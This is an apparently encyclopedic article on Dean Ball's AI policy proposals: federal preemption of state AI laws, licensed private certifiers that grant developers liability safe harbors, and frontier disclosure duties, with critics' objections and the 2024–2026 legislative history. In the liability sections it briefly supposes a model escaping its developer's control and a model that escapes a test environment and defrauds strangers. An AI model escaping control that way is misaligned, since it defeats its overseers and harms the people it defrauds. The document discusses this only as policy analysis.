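# Dean Ball's AI policy proposals, from the Mercatus Center onward

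## Dean Ball, the Mercatus Center and Hyperdimensional

Dean W. Ball is an American writer on AI policy. Since early 2024 he has written, mainly in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, about how the United States should govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which a handful of companies build. Three proposals recur in that work. Ball wants a federal law that overrides state laws on AI development (preemption). He wants government to license private organizations that set safety standards for AI developers and certify those that meet them. He has also come to support disclosure and oversight duties for the frontier companies. All three proposals have roots in his time at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University in Virginia. He has since worked in the White House and, from July 2026, at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

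### From state policy to AI

Ball came to AI from state and local policy. After earning a history degree, he worked at the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, and ran the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation. He then managed a program at Stanford's Hoover Institution that, according to his *Biography*, supplied state and local governments with research on economic development, workforce training and tax policy. He started the newsletter Hyperdimensional while still in that job. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, an educational body on whose board Ball sits, says the newsletter grew out of a grant to write a column on AI.

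In Hyperdimensional's opening post, Ball promised an informed case for techno-optimism, an honest account of what AI can technically do, and lessons from earlier general-purpose technologies. He also listed legal questions he meant to explore. One, which has occupied him ever since, was how far responsibility for the misuse of a technology lies with its users and how far with its makers. He called his outlook classical liberal, meaning that government's main jobs are to keep citizens secure, uphold the rule of law and protect property. He doubted that the state could make the spread of AI "beneficial", because he thought no one knew what that word concretely meant in this context. Two years later he put the underlying attitude more bleakly, calling the state "a kind of tragic necessity" in a passage that Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* quotes against him.

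In *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, published in Hyperdimensional in early 2024, Ball urged government to build things instead of legislating outcomes, starting with computing power for academic researchers. Stanford had several hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the newest for AI work, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of 2024. Universities could not keep up, and the leading companies were publishing less of what they learned, even though basic scientific problems (how a model works inside, how reliably it obeys human values) remained open.

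SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill that Ball otherwise opposed, included a public computing cluster. Ball liked the idea but wanted the federal government to build it. He argued that a state cluster would favor Californian researchers and make states bid against each other for scarce chips, and California had a $68 billion budget deficit. He preferred the National AI Research Resource, a federal program whose pilot had begun subsidizing researchers' cloud computing in January 2024. Its planners estimated that the full program would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025, as a government official, Ball co-chaired the pilot's steering committee.

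Ball joined Mercatus as a research fellow at the start of April 2024 to work on AI policy and help develop a new program on AI and progress, the Alexander Hamilton Institute reported. Mercatus studies public policy from a market-friendly standpoint, and the economist Tyler Cowen chairs it. Benjamin Klutsey, then its incoming executive director, described its purpose as producing "the talent, ideas, and programs that uphold and advance the classical liberal tradition" in George Mason University's *Benjamin Klutsey is the Mercatus Center’s next executive director* (2024).

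The Mercatus Center published Ball's more modest work, while most of his larger proposals came out elsewhere. Its *Dean W. Ball* page lists policy briefs on AI for state and local leaders, on training workers to apply AI, and on automated materials science. It also lists a comment on draft federal guidance about model misuse and a research paper on deepfakes, in which Ball recommended holding people who spread malicious content liable and avoiding unenforceable mandates. Mercatus also reposted newsletter essays, including a two-part history of liability law.

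### The ideas behind the proposals

Ball takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek a distinction between rules of process and rules that aim at a goal. "Drive on the right" is a rule of process, because it lets strangers share a road without anyone deciding where they should go. A plan that assigned each driver a destination would aim at a goal. Ball's own example, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is the US Constitution, which lays down how to settle disputes and leaves most outcomes open. He wants rules of process for AI. A statute requiring AI to be beneficial would force some official to decide what counts as a benefit, whereas a statute about who may write standards, who audits the auditors and who can revoke a license would leave that question to be contested over time. The distinction is less clean in practice, since Ball's process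 rules themselves serve a goal, the prevention of physical harm and loss of property.

Ball's main argument against a central AI regulator comes from public choice economics. Economists in this school study an agency as a group of people with careers, budgets and political patrons, and ask what those people will probably do, whatever the statute intended. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written a few months into the Mercatus job, Ball imagines an employee of a new agency set up to guard against catastrophic AI risk. No catastrophe comes, and the employee has little to do but file safety paperwork. Meanwhile, parents start taking their children out of public schools and teaching them with AI. Teachers' unions, which are powerful in most states, press legislators, who then press the agency because it regulates the models parents are using. The employee rechecks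 a developer's safety certificate, decides it is inadequate and sends a subpoena. In the next session, the legislators reward the agency with more staff and wider powers.

The story is a good one, but nearly every step in it is a "perhaps". A reader who shared Ball's worries made a sharp objection in the comments under the essay. If no agency exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will write a new law in a panic, under the same bad incentives, and it will probably be broader than a modest law passed beforehand. Ball has since partly conceded the point. In the 2025 paper he accepts that interest groups will put pressure on any regulation of almost any technology, and he argues more narrowly that a single regulator gives them all one place to apply it. He therefore asks why regulation, if it is a valuable service, should have a monopoly supplier.

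Both arguments rest on the claim that nobody yet knows how to govern AI. Ball thinks legislators who regulate first have the order "backwards" (quoted in the Alexander Hamilton Institute's summary of an early essay), because they would punish developers for bad outcomes before anyone has a technical standard for a properly working model. For example, a law against irresponsible use of AI wouldn't help a doctor work out whether using a model to help diagnose patients exposes her to a malpractice claim, but a good test of how often the model misreads scans would help a great deal. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball calls for a whole industry of such tests.

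Ignorance about AI can be a reason for caution about the technology as much as about laws to regulate it. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Ball for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that runs a podcast, asked how someone who admits that past technological revolutions sometimes left people worse off can oppose most attempts to steer this one. Ball answered that his great fear was locking in a poor arrangement and so creating the world everyone hoped to avoid. That is a reason to oppose rules that are hard to undo, but a much weaker reason to oppose rules meant to gather information. This difference helps explain why Ball, who began as a skeptic of AI regulation, could later support requiring companies to disclose more.

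### The legal terms, in one case

Suppose a stranger uses a chatbot to pose as a bank and talks a retired woman out of her savings. The police cannot find him, so she sues the company that developed the chatbot.

She has no contract with that company, so her claim lies in tort, the law under which one party must compensate another for a wrongful injury or loss. Much of tort law is common law, which judges make by deciding individual cases. State courts hear the great majority of tort suits, so the answer may differ from one state to the next. Ball calls tort liability "ambient", meaning that it applies unless a legislature passes a statute removing it, so she can sue even if there is no AI law. Software companies have mostly escaped tort liability so far, partly because their terms of service disclaim responsibility and partly because courts built the doctrine around physical products and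 physical harm.

Under a negligence rule, the woman wins only if the developer took less than reasonable care, which the court judges by what a reasonable person would have done in the developer's place. Proof that the developer had skipped an ordinary fraud filter would help her. Under strict liability, the developer pays however good its filters were. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball gives the example of a neighbor's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbor must pay for the damage even if the fence was excellent.

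Both rules have serious advocates for AI. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for strict liability on the grounds that developing frontier AI resembles keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities that can do great harm even in careful hands. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, prefers negligence because it is flexible enough for such general-purpose systems and takes account of the benefits they bring to others. Ball rejects both for a case like this one. He points out in the 2025 paper that the victims of a telephone swindler cannot sue the phone company, and he wants similar treatment for AI as a technology on which everything else will run. The analogy is weaker than he makes it sound, since a phone line only carries the swindler's words and a chatbot can write them. Ball objects to lawsuits as the means of holding developers responsible, but he does not think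 developers should be free of all responsibility. A few pages earlier, he imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day and calls it unjust to leave the whole burden to the police and the taxpayer.

Two forms of legal protection follow from that. A safe harbor would end the woman's suit if the developer had met conditions set by statute, such as holding a certificate from a licensed private body, even if she could show ordinary carelessness. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court would start by assuming that the developer had taken reasonable care, but she could still win by proving that it had not. Ball prefers the safe harbor because it gives companies more reason to sign up, though he considers the presumption a workable substitute.

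The woman's state legislature might respond to her story by passing a statute that makes AI developers pay for frauds of this kind. Congress could then use preemption to override that statute, or to bar every state from passing one, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks federal law above state law.

### After Mercatus

Ball made his proposals under several affiliations, which changed quickly. In 2024, as a Mercatus fellow, he published the preemption plan in the legal publication Lawfare with Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. The licensing paper of April 2025 lists three affiliations: Mercatus; the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank; and Fathom, a nonprofit that advocates private governance of AI. Ball was thus a Fathom fellow when he proposed the sort of system Fathom campaigns for, although a note on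 the title page attributes the views to him alone. He also considered duties for frontier companies under more than one affiliation. While at Mercatus, he discussed transparency rules and whistleblower protections on podcasts. In 2026, when Ball was an FAI fellow, he and Ben Buchanan, his counterpart in the Biden administration, called in the *New York Times* for guardrails against catastrophic risk.

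From April to August 2025, Ball was a senior policy advisor at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He describes himself as the "primary staff drafter" of America's AI Action Plan, the strategy the Trump administration released that July. He then joined FAI as a senior fellow, and in March 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, also made him a visiting fellow. On July 6, 2026, he became head of Strategic Futures, a new OpenAI team that works on the company's policy toward frontier AI and its internal governance, while remaining a nonresident fellow at FAI. In *That Untravell'd World*, his Hyperdimensional post announcing the move, he explains that he joined because the laboratories themselves will make or shape many of the most important decisions about governing AI, and he could write about this only in the abstract from outside.

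In *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks ties between business and government, lists Ball among the people it holds responsible for a "colossal waste of resources". Its profile of him, dated August 5, traces his path through think tanks, the White House and the industry, and notes FAI's ties to the billionaires Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Its most pointed criticism concerns the overlap between Ball's policy positions and those of his new employer, OpenAI. The group reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, with preemption of state AI laws among its main priorities. Ball has repeatedly supported preemption, and he and OpenAI had both opposed SB 1047.

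Ball argued for preemption two years before OpenAI hired him, which weakens the crudest version of this charge, but a company may still hire a person because his views already suit it. Ball does not appear to have replied to the profile. In his June announcement, he had said that he took the job because he and OpenAI's leaders share many objectives and values. He also wrote that nobody at the company would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and that he would have turned the job down otherwise, though he accepted limits on discussing litigation and confidential plans. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive he reports to, told Axios for *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that the two sides "won't always agree on everything". Ball's editorial independence covers what he writes under his own name, but not the legislative proposals his team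 drafts for OpenAI.

The move has not made Ball popular with the administration he once served, either. Two weeks after he started at OpenAI, a senior Pentagon official publicly attacked his views on regulation. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) treated the dispute as a possible problem for OpenAI's relations with the government.

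## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Ball has published two plans for preemption. His 2024 plan with Alan Rozenshtein would have stopped states from regulating AI models and would not have created any federal rules in their place. His 2025 draft statute would suspend some state laws for three years and, in exchange, impose permanent federal disclosure duties on large developers. Between the two plans, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a far broader ban on state AI laws.

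### SB 1047 and the Lawfare plan

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) criticized an early version, which would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure in the state, or a mass-casualty event involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen compliance.

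Ball and Rozenshtein wondered how any developer could make such a promise. They asked whether OpenAI would have caused the damage if a Russian speaker used ChatGPT to write a phishing email to an American power plant. According to Hyperdimensional's *Texas Plows Ahead*, a later version of the bill required only "reasonable care" to avoid harms above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

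Most of the Lawfare article concerns whether states or Congress should regulate AI, so it would also apply to a better-drafted bill. Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California's state salaries could attract people able to oversee frontier AI, and noted that its legislators have no access to classified intelligence. They feared that a product sold everywhere over the internet would have to satisfy a patchwork of state rules. The objection they considered most fundamental was that California, where most of the leading companies are based, could decide how much risk to accept for the whole country, including people who have no vote there. This objection doesn't depend on the risk being small. They granted that SB 1047 would be a good bet for anyone convinced that catastrophe was near, but wanted Congress to decide whether to make that bet.

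The fear that state AI laws will create a patchwork is in tension with the fear that California will decide for the whole country. California would decide for everyone only if its standard spread nationally, as its car emissions rules did, and companies would then face one rule rather than a patchwork.

The argument also depends on Congress making decisions about AI, and Ball and Rozenshtein thought it might already have done so. A Senate working group had just recommended $32 billion for AI research and the enforcement of existing laws, and had given model regulation a low priority. Ball and Rozenshtein saw this as a possible sign of deliberate restraint. Hester and Marcus (2025), in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*, saw the same inactivity as neglect. Katie Fry Hester is a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and Gary Marcus is an emeritus psychologist at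 New York University. They counted 31 states that passed AI laws or resolutions in 2024, and argued that without the states nobody would press companies to spend money on safety. They were opposing the broader ban that the Senate later rejected, and much of what they wanted to protect, such as state laws on election deepfakes, would probably have survived the Lawfare plan. But their objection applies in full to the plan's approach to catastrophic risk, because the plan would have removed the states' rules while Congress had none.

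To limit how much state law would be preempted, Ball and Rozenshtein sorted AI rules into three levels. A requirement to test a model before release regulates the model, a rule on how insurers may use AI regulates a use, and a fraud statute that applies whether or not the offender used AI regulates conduct. They wanted Congress to preempt state rules on models and leave the other two kinds alone as far as possible, though they admitted that the levels overlap and that some rules on use or conduct would be preempted too.

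They offered Congress three ways to write the law:

- **Protect the distribution of open-weight models.** Anyone can alter a model whose parameters are public, so few developers would publish one if they had to answer for what strangers did with it. Congress could bar states from hindering publication. It could add that a state rule which would hinder open models may not apply to closed ones either, a clause that would have freed ChatGPT from SB 1047 as well.
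- **Reserve technical standards for federal agencies**, chiefly the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A state could still refuse to buy software that ignored NIST's guidance, but could not impose standards on private businesses.
- **Limit what states may do about liability.** They could go no further than a rebuttable presumption that the user is responsible for what the user does with a model.

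The liability option rests on a comparison with cars. When a car hits a pedestrian, a court can tell whether the brakes failed or the driver was looking at a phone, because engineers know how working brakes perform. Nobody had an equivalent standard for AI models. Ball and Rozenshtein denied wanting anything like Section 230, the federal law that shields internet platforms from suits over what their users post, and expected the presumption to change as standards improved.

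### The Colorado and Texas discrimination bills

By early 2025 Ball was more worried about laws against algorithmic discrimination, which the Lawfare plan would mostly have left in place. Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful bias in decisions that software helps to make. Colorado's SB 205, passed in May 2024, applies when AI is a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", for example about a job, a loan or a school place. A business using such a system must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation*. It must also write a risk management plan and assess the system's likely effects. The system's developer has duties too. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but complained of its complexity. A state task force then spent months on it without agreeing on what "substantial factor" should mean.

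Ball (2025), in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, listed a dozen states considering similar bills and showed that Virginia's bill contained an exemption taken almost word for word from the European Union's AI Act. He therefore used a European estimate of that act's compliance cost, 5 to 17 percent of a company's spending on AI. He considered the benefit modest, because a *Washington Post* survey of police departments had found eight false arrests caused by faulty facial recognition and civil rights law already lets victims sue over a biased algorithm. He thought the new laws mostly added paperwork before any harm had occurred.

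The cost estimate is rough, as Ball acknowledged, because it predates ChatGPT. The benefit side is weaker, because the eight arrests are only those that reporters found. Ball's other example, a hospital algorithm that recommended less care for black patients because hospitals had historically spent less on them, weakens his argument, since patients harmed this way may never learn that an algorithm was involved and so are unlikely to sue.

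The Texas bill, HB 1709, was harsher than Colorado's law. It would have created a state AI council with power to write binding rules on "ethical" AI, and it left room for claims of disparate impact, in which a practice counts as discriminatory because it hurts a protected group, regardless of intent. In Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that an employer who used software to draft the job description, place the advertisement, screen out bots, filter applicants, schedule interviews, parse résumés and set the salary for a single hire would need seven separate impact assessments, and could be fined between $350,000 and $1.4 million for skipping them. This was a broad reading of the bill, which defined a substantial factor as one that weighs more than any other in the decision. A scheduling tool rarely has that much influence on who gets hired.

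Texas did not pass that version. The law Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 sets a higher "intent" standard for bias, according to DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that under this standard, disparate impact alone does not prove an intent to discriminate. The legislature dropped one of the features Ball disliked most without a federal statute forcing it to. That is some evidence for letting states correct their own mistakes, though Colorado's long deadlock is evidence against it.

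### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. Supporters in the Senate renamed the ban a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to federal broadband money. The Senate then struck the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) gives the date of the vote as July 1.

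Later that month the White House released the AI Action Plan, which Ball had helped to draft. It was milder, since a strategy document cannot override state law. The plan said that agencies awarding AI funding should consider a state's AI rules and avoid funding states with burdensome ones, but that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules obstructed the commission's work.

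### The draft act of 2025

Ball published a full draft statute after leaving government. He explained it in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, part of which the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) also posted on October 2, 2025. He doubted that Congress would agree on a complete framework, so he proposed that large developers disclose more to the public in exchange for states holding back on AI laws for three years.

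*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) sets out two disclosure duties. One requires a developer to publish a model specification, which states how its model is meant to act. This duty applies if the developer makes a language model mainly for children, or if it averages 25 million monthly users in the United States and minors may foreseeably be among them. The specification must list the rules that no user can override and explain whose instructions prevail when instructions conflict. An annex must cover the protection of minors, including measures against sexual content and against helping users harm themselves.

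The other duty concerns catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Any company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months must publish a safety and security framework. Ball's essay loosely describes this threshold as annual spending. In the framework, the company must state which capabilities it regards as dangerous, how it tests for them, what would make it halt training or deployment, and which executive is accountable. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its own models. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it could comply by publishing lax ones.

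The duties have different triggers because each duty suits a different kind of business. Character.AI, which made popular companion chatbots, probably had enough users that it would have to publish a specification, but spent too little on research to have to publish a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence was spending heavily on research and planned to release nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. It would have to publish a safety framework, but a specification would be pointless while nobody could use its product.

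Companies could withhold trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explained why and kept the full text for five years. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties, with fines if necessary. The draft leaves compensation for harm to the common law, which Ball had by then come to trust more. It directs courts to consider how the developer distributed a model and who had real control over it when the harm occurred.

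The three-year bar covers algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure requirements and mental health. In these areas, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that puts new substantive obligations on developers, to the extent that those obligations regulate how developers build, train, test or release models. The essay mentions only enacting such laws, but the draft's ban on enforcement would also suspend some existing ones. States keep their general laws on consumer protection, civil rights, contracts, crime and privacy, and they may still regulate the people and businesses that use or deploy AI. The disclosure duties remain after the bar lapses.

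### Four state laws under the two plans

The plans differ most clearly when applied to particular laws. California's SB 53, which the governor signed shortly before Ball's draft appeared, requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage safety and protects employees who report dangers.

| State law | Lawfare plan (2024) | Draft act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Blocks it | Blocks disclosure requirements, probably not the safety duty |
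| SB 205, Colorado | Leaves most of it | Suspends developers' duties, leaves those of businesses using AI |
| SB 53, California | Unclear | Suspends the disclosure duties, leaves whistleblower protection |
| A rule on therapists' use of AI | Leaves it | Leaves it |

California could have passed SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care against mass-casualty attacks again after Ball's act took effect, unless a court found that it conflicted with the federal disclosure rules. The duty has nothing to do with pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Ball does not seem to have intended this. In his essay, he says he tried to cover every area where state laws might foreseeably conflict or come too early, and he mentions bioweapons among the subjects of the state laws that worry him.

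The draft also does little about the costs Ball described in Texas. It would relieve the companies that build the software but leave states free to regulate employers, and in his hiring example the employer would have to complete all seven impact assessments.

It is unclear whether the Lawfare plan would preempt SB 53. The law regulates developers, which puts it at the model level, but Ball and Rozenshtein wanted to stop licenses, technical standards and liability rules, and SB 53 is none of these. The 2025 draft addresses it directly and would suspend a state disclosure duty and impose a similar federal one.

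Ball gives rules for mental health professionals as an example of what states could still pass. A rule requiring a chatbot company to detect suicidal users is harder to classify. OpenAI both develops ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so it is both a developer and a deployer under the draft's definitions. A state could present such a rule as regulating deployment, and the company would reply that it has to retrain the model to comply. It is unclear from the draft's text which side would win.

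### Preempting before there is a federal rule

The legal researcher Charlie Bullock makes the main case against preempting early. In *AI Federalism* (2025), he argues that Congress should override state laws only once it knows how it wants to regulate, and only as far as its own rules reach. He responds to Ball and Rozenshtein, who had cited electrical outlets as something the country sensibly standardizes, by pointing out how slowly the United States divided authority over electricity. Cities regulated it at first, and states took over from 1907. In 1935 Congress claimed interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states, a division nobody could have worked out in the 1880s.

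Bullock adds that a ban on state rules deprives Congress of evidence it would need, because no one learns which rules help and which only cost money. A ban also removes a reason for Congress to act, since supporters of preemption no longer have to offer anything in exchange for it. He concedes that a bad early rule can become entrenched, which was Ball and Rozenshtein's reason for not waiting, but observes that the state laws then in force put no significant burden on developers.

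Ball had accepted part of this before Bullock's article appeared. In Hyperdimensional, he credits Bullock with the point that preemption works best where there is clear agreement on how to regulate, and admits that there is no such agreement on AI. He concedes that Congress can hardly choose which state laws to override before it has settled on its own policy. He still prefers a pause because he thinks the sheer number of state laws will distract developers and hold back the technology, even if the laws never conflict.

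Bullock thinks the draft strikes roughly the right balance, but he finds the mental health category too broad and suspects Ball meant only laws on AI that provides therapy. He also thinks three years may be too long and suggests two, since ChatGPT had not yet come out three years before he wrote.

The draft does well by Bullock's test on transparency, where a federal rule would replace the state ones, but badly on algorithmic pricing, where Congress would suspend state rules without having decided anything about the issue itself. Discrimination falls in between, because federal civil rights law would still apply.

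### Federal preemption in 2026

Bullock had predicted that preemption could pass through the normal legislative process only as part of a bargain, because it would need several Democratic votes in the Senate. In November 2025 Republicans tried to avoid a bargain by adding a preemption clause to the annual defense bill. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026) recounts that President Trump was demanding a single federal standard at the time. Republicans dropped the clause, which Senate Majority Leader John Thune called "controversial" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

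Trump signed an executive order in December calling for a national framework, but executive orders cannot repeal state statutes. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit to block Colorado's SB 205 two weeks after Elon Musk's company xAI filed it in April 2026, according to the tracker *AI State Legislation*. The department argues that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to adjust results by demographic group. A victory on that ground could invalidate Colorado's law and others like it, but it would not stop states from regulating AI in other ways.

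In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the bargain in a draft of the Great American AI Act. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes the draft, which would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The period and the focus on developers match Ball's draft, but this bar covers development as a whole instead of four subjects. It could override three state laws on frontier developers while leaving rules for companion chatbots alone, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The Institute for Law & AI, which also publishes Bullock's work, advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, but said that a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

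Obernolte and Trahan then moved in that direction on July 23, when they and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as part of the same framework. It combines compulsory safety frameworks and independent assessment with preemption. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes auditing of AI companies, welcomed its "narrower preemption" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill would override state safeguards and lacks a channel for whistleblowers.

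In the Senate, Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would override state AI laws, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. That duty is close to the one in SB 1047, but it would be federal, and Ball and Rozenshtein had said they might accept it at that level. The senators disagree about how far the bill should go, though Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered it the most likely route to a federal AI law in 2026. As of mid-September, they had not published a text, and Congress had not passed a general preemption of state AI laws.

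## Licensed private bodies that certify AI developers

Ball's second proposal would leave most of the regulation of AI developers to private organizations, which government would license and supervise. He set it out in full in April 2025, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, when the California Senate was already considering a similar bill.

Ball's earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *On Private Governance*, defines private governance as all the governing that happens outside formal government, from families to the institutions that run financial markets and the internet. Ball argues that citizens want the state to change its rules slowly and predictably because it can imprison people and seize their property. A private standards body has no such powers, so it can experiment more freely. He compared much of AI policy to arguing about environmental permits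 aboard the first spaceship to Mars. A reader replied that permits would quickly become urgent if a colonist planned to pour toxic chemicals into the water supply. Ball admitted that his approach meant trusting the AI field with a great deal of power, and he also wanted transparency rules and government oversight.

### How certification would work

Under the 2025 paper's scheme, a legislature (ideally Congress) creates a commission of outside appointees and agency heads, such as the director of NIST. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the AI industry. Each body writes its own safety and security standards. A developer that wants a certificate picks a body, meets its standards and submits to an audit every year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbor from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its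 models.

The private body can withdraw a certificate from a developer that breaks the standards, and the commission can withdraw the license of a body that neglects its job. Ball would not give the commission broad power to write rules, because he fears mission creep and political interference.

The safe harbor has deliberate exceptions. A developer loses it by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It does not cover the developer's own use of a model, so if a model escaped from OpenAI's test environment and began defrauding strangers, the victims could still sue OpenAI. It also does not block claims under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. *Putting Private Governance into Action*, a shorter version of the proposal that Ball published in Hyperdimensional, goes further and would exempt a certified developer from "all tort liability" in the state.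 A reader objected that companies need a reason to worry about outcomes as well as procedures, since no set of standards will cover every risk.

One variant in the paper partly answers that objection by limiting the full safe harbor to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage, the figure SB 1047 had used. Suppose a certified developer has been careless with its filters, but not grossly careless, and thieves use its model to steal $40 million from small businesses. The businesses cannot recover anything from the developer. A gang then uses the same model to do $2 billion in damage to a hospital chain's computers. Depending on what the legislature chose, the hospitals could sue as if the developer were not certified, or they could use evidence about the filters to rebut a presumption that the developer took reasonable care.

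Ball himself points out that courts usually work out the size of a loss during a lawsuit, which the safe harbor is meant to prevent. The statute would therefore have to name a neutral party to estimate the damage beforehand. If the loss were around $500 million, that estimate could decide the case.

The idea of competing private regulators comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In their version, as Ball quotes it, companies "must choose a regulator", though they may switch. Ball makes joining voluntary and relies on the safe harbor to attract developers. He would also wait for enough data before setting numerical targets for the private bodies, such as a count of injuries linked to the models they oversee. A developer that thinks the courts would burden it less can stay out, and Ball welcomes this as a market test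 of his scheme against ordinary law.

The policy writer Anton Leicht worries about that freedom in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*. A company convinced that its next model will transform the world may not care about later lawsuits, so it has little reason to accept an auditor's conditions. Leicht grants that such cases are unusual, but he thinks they account for many of the ways AI could go badly wrong. He concludes that government would still need the ability to step in before a release, and he fears it would let that ability weaken once private bodies seemed to have AI under control.

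Ball's scheme alone cannot resolve this objection, because a company can opt out of every obligation in it. The disclosure duties in his later draft statute are compulsory and would apply to a company that opted out, but they would mainly require it to publish its plans.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more sympathetic in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*. He found the idea appealing and debated it with Ball in the margins of a shared document. They reached no conclusion, and Brundage was not sure he still endorsed everything he had written there.

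### What happens to a lax certifier

Since developers choose their certifier, a certifier can win business by going easy on them. Ball's safeguard is collective punishment. In his example, Companies A and B both choose Private Regulator C, the most lenient on the market. B's models then cause a major harm, and the commission revokes C's license after finding that C supervised them badly. A loses its protection along with B, even if its own models were safe. That risk gives A a reason to choose a stricter certifier from the start.

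Now suppose that C certifies most of the industry. Revoking its license would expose nearly every leading developer to lawsuits on the same day, and the remaining certifiers might not have enough staff to certify them all. A commission of agency heads and political appointees would be tempted to issue a stern warning instead. The more developers choose C, the less likely the commission is to revoke its license. Developers can foresee this, so a rule that should spread them across certifiers could give them a reason to choose the same one.

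Ball's newsletter version ends better, with the innocent company easily finding another certifier while the guilty one struggles to. But if switching is that easy, A risked little by joining C. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct. He does not propose fining certifiers, which would give the commission a milder penalty, or limiting each certifier's market share, which would stop C from growing so large.

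National security could make the problem worse. Leicht expects government to treat the most advanced models as strategic assets. It might exempt them from private oversight, which would favor some developers and burden the rest. Or it might require certifiers to protect developers' secrets from foreign spies. Leicht considers this the better outcome, but the expense would keep new certifiers out. Ball hopes for specialized bodies serving open-weight models, startups that sell AI agents, or healthcare, and some of those might not need elaborate security. For the most advanced models, the more likely result is one or two large certifiers that the commission can't risk closing.

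Another of Ball's readers doubted that any existing safety assessment was good enough to support a certificate. Ball answers that certifiers would compete to invent better ones, using AI to write tests and monitor compliance. Until they succeeded, developers would get full legal protection based on immature tests.

### The alternatives Ball rejects

Ball had earlier opposed a central regulator on the grounds that every interest group would lobby it. The paper adds that Congress might not fund it. Both parties support export controls on AI chips, yet the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them uses outdated computer systems and, when Ball wrote, faced a possible budget cut. He also doubts that companies would share sensitive safety findings with an agency that might use them in an enforcement case. Antitrust law makes them wary of sharing directly with one another, so he sees a role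 for a neutral private go-between. The funding problem also applies to his own proposal, because the licensing commission would be a government body that has to judge highly technical work.

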